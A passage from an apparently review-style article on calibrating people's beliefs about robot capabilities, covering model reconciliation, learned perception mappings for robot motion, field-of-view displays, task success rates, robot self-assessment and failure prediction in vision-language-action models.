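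Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise research on AI-assisted decisions for measuring trust calibration and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts, in largely the same way. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy a system is and count how often people follow it. The drone experiments have this problem because they use the choice of automatic inspection as evidence that someone overtrusts the drone, and the choice of manual inspection as evidence that a cue has corrected them. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) also notes that poorly calibrated trust can produce high reliance.

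Pagliarani and colleagues recommend comparing people's estimates of a success rate with the measured rate. Researchers could separate calibration from reliance by making this comparison both before and after a cue.

Benk and Sokol also argue that trust calibration suits only problems with known options and a clear standard of success. They imagine a hiker who follows an app's correct advice about which path is shorter, then slips and is injured in a storm because that path has no shelter. The hiker was right to trust the app about distance but asked about the wrong thing. This objection matters less for pothole reports, which are either right or wrong, than for a household robot whose user may care about safety, speed and independence at once.

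### Explaining a mismatch

Choices reveal very little when a person has no alternative. Okamura limits his method to tasks that either the person or the machine could do. Someone with a severe motor impairment may need a robot arm to pick up a cup, so their use of it is weak evidence of how capable they think it is. But if they ask why it can't pick up a particular cup, they reveal that they expected it to be able to.

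A robot can answer such questions through *model reconciliation*, which means explaining the differences between its own model of a situation and the person's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and a colleague introduced the term in 2017 in research on automated planning. When their robot's plan is best according to its own model but looks wrong to the person, the robot searches for the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look best to the person too.

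Suppose a delivery robot has to take a tray upstairs. The stairs would take one minute and the lift takes three, so a person who thinks the robot can climb stairs is surprised when it chooses the lift. Their models differ in three ways:

| Fact | Person's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot climb stairs? | Yes | No |
| Does the lift need a key card? | No | Yes, and the robot has one |
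| How full is the battery? | 90% | 60% |

The robot only has to say that it can't climb stairs, because the lift is then the best route in the person's model too. The other two facts wouldn't change which route looked best, so the robot leaves them out. This keeps the explanation short, but the person still has wrong beliefs that could matter later, perhaps when a longer errand would drain the battery.

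Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose what a robot should say by calculating how much each statement would reduce the gap between the two models. If a person considers four goals equally likely, they need two bits of information to identify the right one. Hearing that the robot will enter a corridor gives them no information if it would do so for every goal, but hearing that it will pick up a red circle gives them both bits if it would do that for only one. In simulated warehouse scenarios, this method helped people understand the robot's goal much sooner than hearing its steps in order. The study was about plans, but a robot could use the same calculation to decide which of its limits to mention.

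### A robot arm that answers questions

Both approaches need a model of what the person believes. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) try to do without a complete one. They work with a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of objects and actions to find the mismatch.

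| What the user asks about | What the robot explains |
|---|---|
| Grasping a toy pineapple | It doesn't know this kind of object |
| Grasping a purple mug | It can't find one in the scene |
| Cutting an apple | It hasn't learned this action |
| Pouring into a green mug | It has to be holding a container of liquid first |
| Grasping an apple within its abilities | It can do this |

In the first four, the user overestimates what the robot knows or can do at that moment, and in the last, the user underestimates it. Each answer concerns a specific object or action, so the robot can correct one belief without lowering the user's trust in everything else it does.

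The user can also correct the robot. If it wrongly says it can't open a microwave because the door is already open, the user can tell it the door is closed, and the robot updates its record. If it has missed an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or ask the user to guide its hand to the object. But teaching it a new kind of object or action usually requires an expert.

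This addresses a weakness of the drone's detector, which always treats a disagreement as the person's mistake. But the robot may now replace a correct belief with a user's wrong one. If a user insists that a closed door is open, the arm could hit the door unless the robot checks again before moving.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Its suggestions for solving a problem were right 78% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as an IKEA product name for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a dictionary of these names raised accuracy for unmet conditions to 92%.

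These scores are averages of ratings by one of the researchers and by the language model that wrote the explanations, so neither rater was independent, though they mostly agreed. The researchers also gave the real arm its commands themselves and have not yet run a user study. The results therefore show that the system can usually find the cause of a disagreement, but not that users understand the explanation or predict the arm's abilities better afterwards. Before the researchers added the dictionary, about one in five explanations for unmet conditions was wrong and could have given a user a new false belief.

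The method also depends on people asking the robot to do things. Someone who wrongly thinks the arm can grasp a pineapple will probably find out when they ask for one. Someone who wrongly thinks it can't pour a drink may never ask it to, so the robot gets no sign of the mistake unless it offers to pour.

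## Learning how motion is perceived and choosing motion to change it

A robot that leads someone through a building can't learn much from the person's choices or questions, because the person only follows. It could instead predict how competent its own motion looks. To make this possible, researchers show people many examples of a robot's behaviour and use their ratings to fit a *learned perception mapping*, a model that predicts how people will rate any given behaviour. A program then uses the mapping to search for behaviour that should produce the rating the designer wants.

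Kwon et al. and Gao et al. wrote their own equations for what people would conclude from a movement. A learned mapping relies more on data, but it can only be as good as the question people answered when giving their ratings.

### Following a robot through a virtual warehouse

In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) built such a mapping for a robot guide. They used SEAN Together, a dataset described in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023). Sixty people wore virtual-reality headsets and followed a simulated Fetch robot through a busy warehouse to a destination they didn't know. The robot switched between driving efficiently to the destination, spinning on the spot and heading the wrong way. The simulation paused before and after each switch so that people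 could rate the robot's latest performance from 1 to 5. This produced 2,964 samples, each with eight seconds of movement and the ratings that followed.

Diehl and colleagues used the ratings of how competent the robot was at navigating and how clear its intentions were. They counted 4 and 5 as high and anything lower as low. To predict competence, they described the robot's motion in four ways:

- how its distance from the goal changed
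- how its direction relative to the goal changed
- how far it was turned away from the goal at the start
- how much it rotated in total

The last of these distinguishes a robot that drives straight from one that spins in a full circle, even though both end up facing the way they started.

The researchers then used *k-means clustering*, which groups similar curves and represents each group by its average. This gave ten patterns for the change in distance and eleven for the change in direction. They divided each of the other two measures into four ranges. This makes 10 × 11 × 4 × 4 = 1,760 possible combinations, with fewer than two samples per combination on average. The model estimates the probability of a high rating for each combination.

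### Why the model is causal

A model can predict a robot's ratings from any pattern in the data, but changing them requires knowing what causes them. Diehl and colleagues give the example of a follower who stands close to the robot. Closeness may go with high ratings only because people stay close when they think the robot knows the way, so moving a person closer may not improve their opinion. A search that ignored this might make the robot stop until the follower caught up, although stopping suddenly can make it look incompetent.

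The researchers therefore used a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The arrows run from the robot's motion to perceived competence, and from there to the follower's movement. Because the follower's movement is an effect, the search never includes changes to it.

Diehl and colleagues drew the arrows by hand because they had too few samples to learn them reliably, and estimated only the probabilities from the data. Their model therefore assumes that the arrows point the right way and that nothing missing from the diagram affects both the robot's motion and its rating. The researchers acknowledge that the second assumption fails, because they left out walls and pedestrians. A crowded aisle could make the robot turn away from the goal and also annoy the follower, and the model would then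 attribute the low rating to the turn. In the model's favour, the robot's program determined when it would spin or go the wrong way, so the largest differences in its motion didn't depend on what the follower thought of it.

### Searching for the smallest change

When the model predicts a low rating, the search looks for the smallest change that would raise it. It changes one variable at a time by one step, and checks all combinations one step away before any that are two steps away. It also tries changing the robot's movement before trying a different starting angle, which the robot can't choose after the fact. The search stops at the first combination that occurs more than five times in the data and has a predicted probability above 0.9 of getting a high rating.

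The minimum number of samples keeps the search away from rare movements, but it is small. If the probabilities are simple proportions, a combination with six to ten samples passes only if every rating was high. A movement that people rate highly 70% of the time would get all high ratings in six samples about 12% of the time. A search that checks many combinations will therefore sometimes stop at one that was rated highly by chance.

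### Better predictions than a random forest

Diehl and colleagues tested the model on one person at a time, after fitting it to everyone else. They compared it with a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees and had been the best of several earlier models on this data. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted high ratings that were correct) with recall (the share of actual high ratings that the model found) and has a maximum of 1.

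| Predicting competence | Causal model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The causal model did better mainly by finding more of the high ratings, and it did so without the facial expressions that the random forest used. But its advantage is modest, and the researchers chose the number of clusters using the same 60 people, which may have raised its score slightly.

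A higher F1 also doesn't show that the arrows are right. A follower's distance from the robot could predict the rating very well even if it were purely an effect. To test the arrows, researchers have to change the robot's motion and see whether ratings change as the model predicts.

### What 80 viewers thought

Diehl and colleagues did this with 20 scenes in which the model had predicted a low rating. The follower had given a low rating in ten of them, and the model was wrong in the other ten. They made a second video of each scene with the motion that the search found. They then recruited 80 people online, 40 for each set of scenes, to watch both versions, shown from above, and rate the robot's competence from 1 to 5.

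| Follower's own rating of the original | Viewers' average, original motion | Viewers' average, new motion |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 3) | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| High (4 or 5) | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The increases were 1.63 and 0.73 points, both highly significant. Diehl and colleagues describe them as improvements of 83% and 27%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

The researchers had asked viewers how they believed the *follower* perceived the robot. The second row of the table suggests the viewers were bad at guessing. Every follower in those scenes had given the original motion a 4 or 5, yet viewers' guesses averaged 2.69. Diehl and colleagues suggest the model had found extra cases in which an average user might want the robot to move differently. But viewers who see arrows moving on a map may be unable to tell what a follower thinks. Zhang and colleagues had already found that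 human observers usually predicted followers' ratings less well than machine-learning models did.

Viewers also rated the new motion lower than the model's threshold would suggest. If 90% of them had given it a 4 or 5, the average would have been at least 3.7 even if everyone else had given it a 1, but both averages were lower.

The way the researchers made the videos may explain some of this. They couldn't know how people would have reacted to the new motion, so the follower and pedestrians moved as before. In some scenes the robot pulled away from its follower, which could have made it look inconsiderate, although a real follower might have kept up. In one scene the robot headed towards a wall. It also sometimes moved towards the goal without fully facing it, which a robot with ordinary wheels can't do.

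### Earlier mappings: timing, cleaning routes and sound

Zhou and colleagues, who found that pausing made an arm seem less competent and less confident, also modelled why people might see a pause as a lack of confidence. In their model, an onlooker assumes that the robot gathers information as it moves and sees better when it is still. The onlooker expects the robot to choose a timing with a low cost, where

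cost = k × duration + 1/(certainty at the end).

Suppose a robot learns nothing while moving, and a pause adds 1 to its certainty without making the whole movement longer. If the robot starts with a certainty of 0.5, the pause lowers the second term from 2 to 0.67. If it starts at 1, the term falls only from 1 to 0.5, so an unsure robot gains more from pausing. If the probability of each timing is proportional to e^(−cost), the unsure robot pauses 79% of the time and the confident one 62%. An onlooker who initially thought the robot was equally likely to be unsure or confident would put the chance that it was unsure at 56% after seeing it pause, and at 36% after seeing it move without a pause.

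The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of confidence, compared with an average of 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random data. Similar models of how heavy the cup seemed and how natural the motion looked had higher correlations (0.93 and 0.90). But each correlation is based on only eight timings and on the same ratings the researchers used to fit the models. The researchers also didn't show people any timings generated by the models.

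Walker, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Behavioral Attributions to Robot Motion During Task Execution*, tested how people perceive the motion of a simulated robot vacuum cleaner. They collected 671 sets of ratings of 126 cleaning routes and found that people's descriptions fell into three groups: competence, brokenness and curiosity. Their model predicts the spread of ratings for a route from 11 features, such as how much of the room the robot covers and how often it repeats itself.

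The search starts with the most efficient route and adds U-turns, shortcuts or repeated passes to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to a target without exceeding a limit on the cost of the task. The researchers set the target at 1.5 standard deviations above average for each description and tried limits of 1, 2, 4 and 12 times the cost of the most efficient route. They then showed the routes to 144 people.

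Allowing less efficient routes made the robot look more broken, as intended, but had no significant effect on how curious it seemed. When the aim was to look competent, less efficient routes made the robot look *less* competent, both in the original home (a correlation of −0.26) and in a new layout (−0.18). The model had overestimated how many people would appreciate extra cleaning, so the search sent the robot over the bedroom repeatedly and then into other rooms. Some viewers thought it was lost. Walker and colleagues suspect that seeing the efficient route for comparison made the longer ones look worse.

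The same model predicted ratings much better than chance. A search that uses such a model can still fail, because it favours routes that the model overrates. Diehl and colleagues' search partly guards against this by recommending only combinations that people have already rated several times.

Sound can change how a movement looks without changing the movement. In *Smooth Operator*, Robinson et al. (2021) added one of three artificial soundtracks to a video of a moving robot and compared them with a quiet version. Depending on the soundtrack, the same movement seemed more or less precise, elegant or jerky. The sounds also made the robot seem less safe, but didn't affect how capable it seemed. In *Music Mode* (2023), by contrast, turning a robot's movements into music made people rate it as more intelligent. A designer could use a mapping from sound to ratings to choose a soundtrack in the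 same way, but the chosen soundtrack wouldn't make the robot any better at its job.

### Performing better, looking better or being judged accurately

A rise in perceived competence can mean several things. In this invented example, capability is a guide robot's chance of reaching its destination without a mistake:

| What changes | True capability | Perceived capability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
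| The robot improves and people notice | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 |
| The robot only looks better | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0 → 0.3 |
| People stop underestimating it | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0 |
| People stop overestimating it | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0 |

Competence ratings would rise equally in the first three cases, even though the second creates overtrust. They would fall in the last case, so a researcher looking for higher ratings would call it a failure.

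Diehl and colleagues measured only ratings, which were viewers' guesses about someone else's opinion. The robot in their videos probably did perform better, because the original motion often included real mistakes and the new motion usually headed for the goal. But the researchers didn't measure how well it navigated or ask anyone to predict how it would do next, so the study shows that the method can make motion look more competent but doesn't show that it makes people judge the robot more accurately.

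Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, measured performance on a real robot. They put a simplified version of Diehl and colleagues' model on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, and had it drive through corridors. Whenever the model predicted that the standard navigation program would look incompetent, it took over the steering for a second at a time. The researchers compared this with the standard program alone on ten routes of each kind:

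| Standard program → with the model | Straight | Corner | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time moving closer to the goal | 99% → 99% | 72% → 94% | 87% → 98% |
| Time standing still | 1% → 6% | 47% → 11% | 12% → 8% |
| Path efficiency (1 is a straight line) | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| Predicted competence | 93% → 81% | 25% → 65% | 74% → 88% |

The model clearly helped around obstacles. At corners, the robot spent far less time standing still but took less direct paths. On straight routes, where the standard program was already nearly perfect, the model's interventions made the robot stop more often and lowered its predicted competence.

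The model also sometimes steered the robot towards or close to walls, because it has no information about them. A robot can therefore raise its predicted competence while becoming less safe. It is unknown whether people would have been impressed, because nobody outside the research team rated the robot. The team labelled 57 eight-second stretches of ordinary driving, and their labels agreed closely with the model's, but the team knew the robot well.

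A user study of the lamp-like robot in *ELEGNT* comes closer to changing appearance alone. Twenty-one people watched videos of the lamp doing six tasks, with either plain or expressive movements that reached the same end state. Across six ratings, including perceived intelligence and willingness to interact, the expressive version averaged 56 out of 100 and the plain version 29. In the three practical tasks, such as lighting an object for a photograph, the difference in perceived intelligence was not significant. The robot could do these tasks equally well in both versions, so a difference in ability could not have justified any increase in perceived capability there.

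### Aiming for an accurate belief

A search that accepts only motion with a high predicted rating can't correct overtrust. To calibrate perception in both directions, the target has to depend on what the robot can actually do. Let p be the robot's true chance of success and q(m) the chance that a person would give it after seeing motion m. The robot should then look for the motion that minimises

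(q(m) − p)² + the cost of m to the task,

while avoiding collisions. Suppose it has three motions to choose from:

| Motion | Perceived chance of success | Error if p = 0.9 | Error if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive directly to the goal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Pause, then drive to the goal | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Spin, then drive to the goal | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A search for a perceived chance above 0.9 would choose the direct route every time. The new target favours the direct route for the reliable robot and the pause for the less reliable one, unless the pause hinders the task too much. Walker and colleagues' search can use any target, including a low one, and limits how much the motion can hinder the task, but it would still need a way to set the target from the robot's true capability.

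Researchers would also have to change the ratings to estimates of success rates, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend. A follower who rates the last eight seconds 4 out of 5 hasn't said how likely the robot is to find the next destination.

Diehl and colleagues' model also selects the same motion for everyone, whatever they already believe about the robot. Fitting a separate mapping between motion and perception for each person may be practical. In *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion* (2022), people labelled 40 robot movements in about half an hour, which was enough for the robot to express emotions that they recognised significantly more often than chance. The mapping covers a continuous range of emotions, so the robot can target any emotion in that range. A mapping for perceived capability could work in the same way, though people might find it harder to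 label how capable a robot seems than what mood it appears to be in.

The robot also has to be honest when it uses motion to lower someone's estimate of what it can do, unlike in the staged failures with the bottles, so it should pause only when it is really unsure.

The robot may also have the wrong destination without being unsure of it. In the virtual warehouse, the researchers knew the right destination, so the model could detect when the robot was heading the wrong way. A robot with the wrong destination in its memory would instead measure its progress towards that place. It would drive there directly, the model would predict a high rating, and the search would find nothing to correct. Removing hesitant motion could make this worse if hesitation was the follower's only clue to the mistake.

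To test whether the method corrects both overestimates and underestimates, researchers could use a robot that really gets lost on some routes. If the method worked, followers' estimates of the robot's ability would fall for those routes and rise for the ones it handles well.

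## Displaying a robot's limits: field of view, warnings and success rates

A robot's movements only hint at its limits, but a display can show them directly. It might mark the area the robot can see, give its success rate for a task, or warn that its next action may fail. Designers can look up a camera's field of view, but a robot's chance of success is much harder to know. If the robot gets it wrong, even a clear display will misinform everyone who reads it.

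### Showing what a robot can see

People ask robots for things outside the camera's view. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues describe, a robot was busy at the middle of a table when someone asked it for a cup at the far left. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup and expected it to hand the cup over.

Wang and colleagues designed four displays for Pepper, whose camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side. People see the displays through an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to their view of the room.

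- Deeper eye sockets make Pepper's eyes look sunken, so the sockets seem to block its view to the sides. To match the camera's angle, the centre of the eyeball has to be about as far back as the socket is wide.
- Near-eye blocks stand on either side of the eyes, like a horse's blinkers.
- Extended blocks are panels that run from the sides of the eyes to the table.
- Blocks at the task stand on the table at the edges of the robot's view, with nothing linking them to the robot.

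Forty-one people assembled a model airplane using two screws and two screwdrivers from a table in front of Pepper. For each object, they asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought Pepper could see it, and otherwise said they would get it themselves. Everyone did the task with no display, with deeper eye sockets and with near-eye blocks, in varying order, and then with one of the two displays that reach the table. Nobody found out whether their guesses were right.

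| Display | Correct guesses | Time to decide | Workload (0–100) | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 24 | 5.7 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s | 25 | 5.6 |
| Near-eye blocks | 71% | 9.5 s | 23 | 5.3 |
| Extended blocks | 81% | 6.6 s | 23 | 6.2 |
| Blocks at the task | 95% | 11.4 s | 20 | 5.9 |

The 66% accuracy without a display is only slightly better than the roughly 63% someone would get by assuming that Pepper saw the whole table. Two of the objects were always in view, one never was, and one was in view half the time.

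The differences between displays are less certain than the percentages suggest, because each person made only one guess per display. With blocks at the task, 19 of 20 people guessed correctly, and with extended blocks, 17 of 21 did, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also tested whether people did better than chance with each display, not whether they did better than with no display. Compared with no display (27 of 41 correct), blocks at the task look clearly better and deeper eye sockets (35 of 41) probably better, but near-eye blocks (29 of 41) made almost no difference. The two displays that reach the table always came last, so practice may have raised their scores a little.

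The only clear difference in speed was between the blocks at the task and the extended blocks. Some people took a while to work out what blocks on a table had to do with a robot's eyes, whereas the extended blocks made the connection obvious. Workload and confidence hardly varied. People with no display felt about as sure as people with blocks at the task, although a third of those with no display were wrong.

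Extended blocks could also mislead people. The headset can only add light to a scene, so the panels were semi-transparent, and some people took them for beams showing what the robot saw. One said "the robot had the desired tool highlighted" when the panel was meant to hide that tool. The four people who guessed wrong with this display rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7, compared with about 5.3 to 5.6 for wrong guesses with the eye displays or no display. A display that people misread may well make them more confident in a wrong guess, but four people are too few to establish a pattern.

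A display like this can correct both overestimates and underestimates. Gao and colleagues' arm couldn't put its hand beyond its own reach to show people where the limit was, but blocks on a table can mark both what Pepper can see and what it can't. The blocks show only Pepper's current view, though, and Pepper can turn its head, so someone who took them for a permanent limit would underestimate what it can see.

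### Success rates for household tasks

A robot may see an object clearly and still drop it. *Robot foundation models* are large models, trained on broad data, that let a robot attempt many tasks on request, including untested ones. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* examines what people need to know before asking such a robot to do a task.

The researchers collected results for 16 kitchen tasks from published evaluations of three models. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Before each task, people received some combination of four kinds of information, or none at all. For moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door, these were:

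- the *estimated task success rate*, or ETSR, which was 20%
- an estimated failure, which was that the robot might pick up the wrong object
- the success rate for a similar task, moving a can of soup to the refrigerator, which was 80%
- a failure at the similar task, in which the robot grasped the can and then stopped.

People rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the videos at random, with successes and failures in proportion to the robot's real success rate. They counted people who agreed that they felt confident as predicting success, and everyone else as predicting failure.

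Only ETSR significantly improved these predictions. People who had it were right 61.9% of the time. The researchers don't report a figure for people without it, but someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate across the 16 tasks. Someone who used ETSR in the simplest way, by predicting success whenever it was above 50%, would have been right about 76% of the time.

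The scoring probably explains part of the shortfall. A person who gave a neutral answer about a task with an 80% success rate counted as predicting failure. Asking people for a percentage would have been better, since someone who correctly believes the chance is 80% will still see the robot fail one time in five.

The researchers note that when people were most confident, the average ETSR was only about 76%, which may be a sign of overconfidence. But just one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%, so that average could hardly have been much higher.

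Descriptions of failures didn't significantly improve predictions, but they may help people decide whether to delegate by showing how bad a failure would be. In the delegation example, a failure loses 2 points, and delegating makes sense when the chance of success is above 0.73. If the worst outcome is that the can stays on the table, and this loses only 0.5 points, the threshold drops to about 0.47. One person who watched a robot arm in a follow-up study worried that it would drop a soup can on their ceramic tile floor, a risk that a success rate doesn't describe.

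### Why a similar task can mislead

Most people agreed that the success rate for a similar task was useful (84%, compared with 79% for ETSR), but seeing it didn't significantly improve their predictions.

| Task | Success rate | Similar task | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator | 20% | Move a can of soup to the refrigerator | 80% |
| Wipe a cutting board | 100% | Push down a toaster lever | 20% |
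| Close an oven door | 80% | Push down a toaster lever | 20% |
| Move a banana from sink to stove | 80% | Move a banana from stove to sink | 80% |

Three members of the researchers' laboratory chose the pairs of similar tasks by comparing the skills each task required. Across all 16 tasks, a task's success rate differed from its partner's by an average of 30 percentage points. A guess of 66%, the overall average, for every task would have been off by only 19 points. Someone who predicted success whenever the partner's rate was above 50% would have been right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

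Some of the gap is due to chance, because many of the rates come from five attempts, and two equally hard tasks can produce one success in five and four in five. Several pairs, including the cutting board and the toaster lever, also involved different robots running different models, so the toaster result is very little evidence about the robot with the towel.

Even a success rate for the right task can mislead if the setting changes. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that new lighting, unfamiliar textures or rare combinations of objects can make robots that use these models much less reliable. A rate measured in a laboratory kitchen may therefore be far too high for someone's home.

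### A warning before one action

An average success rate also doesn't show which attempts will fail. A robot that can detect when it is likely to perform badly could warn people just before it acts, so that they can step in. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, reported in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*. Some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, and others did not. Comparing these groups helps separate the value of a warning from the appeal of a robot that gestures.

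As the title indicates, the researchers conclude that the signals improve the interaction. Higher ratings of the robot would, on their own, be weak evidence that people judge its abilities more accurately. If people understand the warnings, they should also step in more often after one and leave the robot alone otherwise.

The payoffs in the delegation example show how much a good warning can help people who already know a robot's average success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds at 80% of its actions. It warns people before a quarter of them, and succeeds at 35% of the actions it warns about and 95% of the rest.

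| What the person does | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|
| Does every task alone | 0.20 |
| Knows the 80% average and always delegates | 0.40 |
| Delegates unless the robot gives a warning | 0.69 |
| Does the same, but the warnings are random | 0.35 |

The average success rate is still useful for deciding whether to use the robot at all, or for planning a day's work. A warning helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act. If the warnings are random, people who follow them do worse than people who ignore them.

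### How a robot estimates its own chances

In the foundation-model study, the robots' "estimates" of their own abilities were success rates that researchers had already measured, so the estimates seemed perfectly accurate. With a new task, a robot has to estimate its success rate itself.

If a robot has a good model of its surroundings, it can simulate the task many times and count how often it succeeds. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people online. Each person helped a simulated robot cross a grid to a goal, and could switch between driving it and letting it drive itself. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself.

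Before a task, the robot simulated 100 attempts. Each attempt earned 100 points for reaching the goal or lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost 1 point for each move. The robot then calculated the ratio of the average gain, counting losing attempts as zero, to the average loss, counting winning attempts as zero. It converted this ratio into a score from −1 to 1 and gave the score one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

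The formula in the paper can produce only half of that scale if it uses the plain ratio, but it works with the ratio's logarithm. The score is then

(G − B) / (G + B).

Suppose 90 of 100 attempts reach the goal, earning 70 points each, and the other 10 end in a crater, scoring −110 each. Then G is 63, B is 11, and the score is 0.70, which is labeled "good". With these payoffs, any chance of success from about 72% to 92% would get the same label, so the label is much less precise than the score.

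Teams failed significantly less often when the robot reported its confidence than when it didn't. They also gave up on more tasks, so some of the improvement came from people abandoning attempts that might have failed. As intended, people drove more themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence. Self-reported trust rose slightly but not significantly.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related experiment with a simulated delivery robot. Supervisors who received two kinds of confidence report completed more deliveries and trusted the robot slightly more. The paper treats this small increase in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration. It may be, but confirming this would have required asking supervisors how often they expected the robot to succeed.

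### What a confident wrong estimate does

Conlon and colleagues also gave some people a robot that picked its confidence label at random. People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, which is a serious problem if a robot misjudges itself. In the delegation example, someone who puts the robot's chance of success at 0.7 when it is really 0.6 does no harm, because they still rightly keep the task. If the robot reported 0.85, they would wrongly hand it over.

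Even the accurate reports may have had this problem. Some of the robots in the experiment made half of their moves partly at random, but the simulations, as the paper describes them, used the plan of a robot that always drove well. If so, the robots that drove poorly reported confidence levels that applied to a much better robot.

One way to catch such errors is to compare a robot's estimates with its results. If it reports an 80% chance of success for a set of tasks, it should complete about 80% of them. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence estimates against observed accuracy, and want a robot to use a fallback when it isn't confident enough that it can act safely. But passing this check isn't enough. A robot that reported 66% for each of the 16 kitchen tasks would be right on average. Its owner would still ask it to move the tea, because identical estimates don't show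 which tasks the robot is likely to fail.

### When an estimate goes out of date

An estimate made before a task can become wrong during it. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) give the example of falling debris blocking a search-and-rescue robot's path. They have the robot make a new estimate whenever something unexpected happens.

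Every second, the robot compares its position with the positions it predicted for that moment, and calculates the probability of a position at least as unexpected as its actual one. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the robot expected to be 3 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If it is at 2.75 metres, the probability is 0.62 and it carries on. If it is at 2 metres, the probability is about 0.05, so it simulates the rest of the task again and reports its new confidence.

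In simulated tests, this measure averaged 0.88 when the robot had information about rough ground on its route, 0.16 when it didn't, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. Each check took about 3 milliseconds, but a new set of ten simulations took about 46 seconds, for a drive the robot was supposed to complete in 60 seconds. A higher threshold made the robot's reports more accurate but also made it spend more time on simulations.

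"Accurate" here means close to what the robot would have reported if it had run the simulations at every step, not close to its actual success rate. The robot also can't tell from surprise alone what caused it. The new simulations include only obstacles the robot has sensed, so a robot slowed by something it can't detect may remain overconfident about the rest of the route.

### Predicting failure in learned robots

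A robot with a map and an explicit plan can simulate itself fairly easily, but many foundation models for robots are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to study whether such models' confidence matches their success, and found that it often doesn't. They propose combining the model's confidence across several versions of the instruction, and adjusting its confidence in each part of an action to fit past results.

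According to *CalVLA* (2026), one reason for the mismatch is that these models learn by imitating demonstrations, which teaches them what to do next but not whether it will work. *CalVLA* therefore trains the model's confidence on the outcomes of its own attempts. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and estimates its chance of success from its internal activity.

Other methods predict failure while the robot is working. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure, because it looks for unusual internal activity and inconsistent planned movements. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, which would give people more time to respond.

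Podolinsky and colleagues tested how well such a detector works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Their detector reads the model's internal activity at every step and produces a failure score. They trained it on what happened before each mistake, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than detect one that had already occurred. An AI model, Gemini, labelled the moment of failure in each video, so the results depend partly on how accurate its labels are.

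Each score below is the average percentage of failures the detector caught in time, across settings that raised false alarms on 0% to 40% of successful attempts. Random alarms would score at most 20.

| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks that may use familiar skills | 68 | 40 |
| Simulation, entirely new skills | 68 | 39 |
| Real robot | 48 | 26 |

The detector did better than most alternatives on new tasks, but on the real robot it was only slightly better than chance. People also need warnings most on unfamiliar tasks, because they have no experience with them.

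Podolinsky and colleagues' method can detect some cases in which it won't work. The designer sets a limit on false alarms and another on missed failures, and the method searches for an alarm threshold that should satisfy both. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits, it found no such threshold and reported that. When it found one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for two older methods.

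As with cues for overtrust, a larger share of alarms are false when the problem is rarer. Suppose a detector catches 70% of failures and raises a false alarm on 20% of successes. If the robot fails at 30% of its tasks, 60% of alarms precede a real failure, but only 16% do if it fails at 5%.

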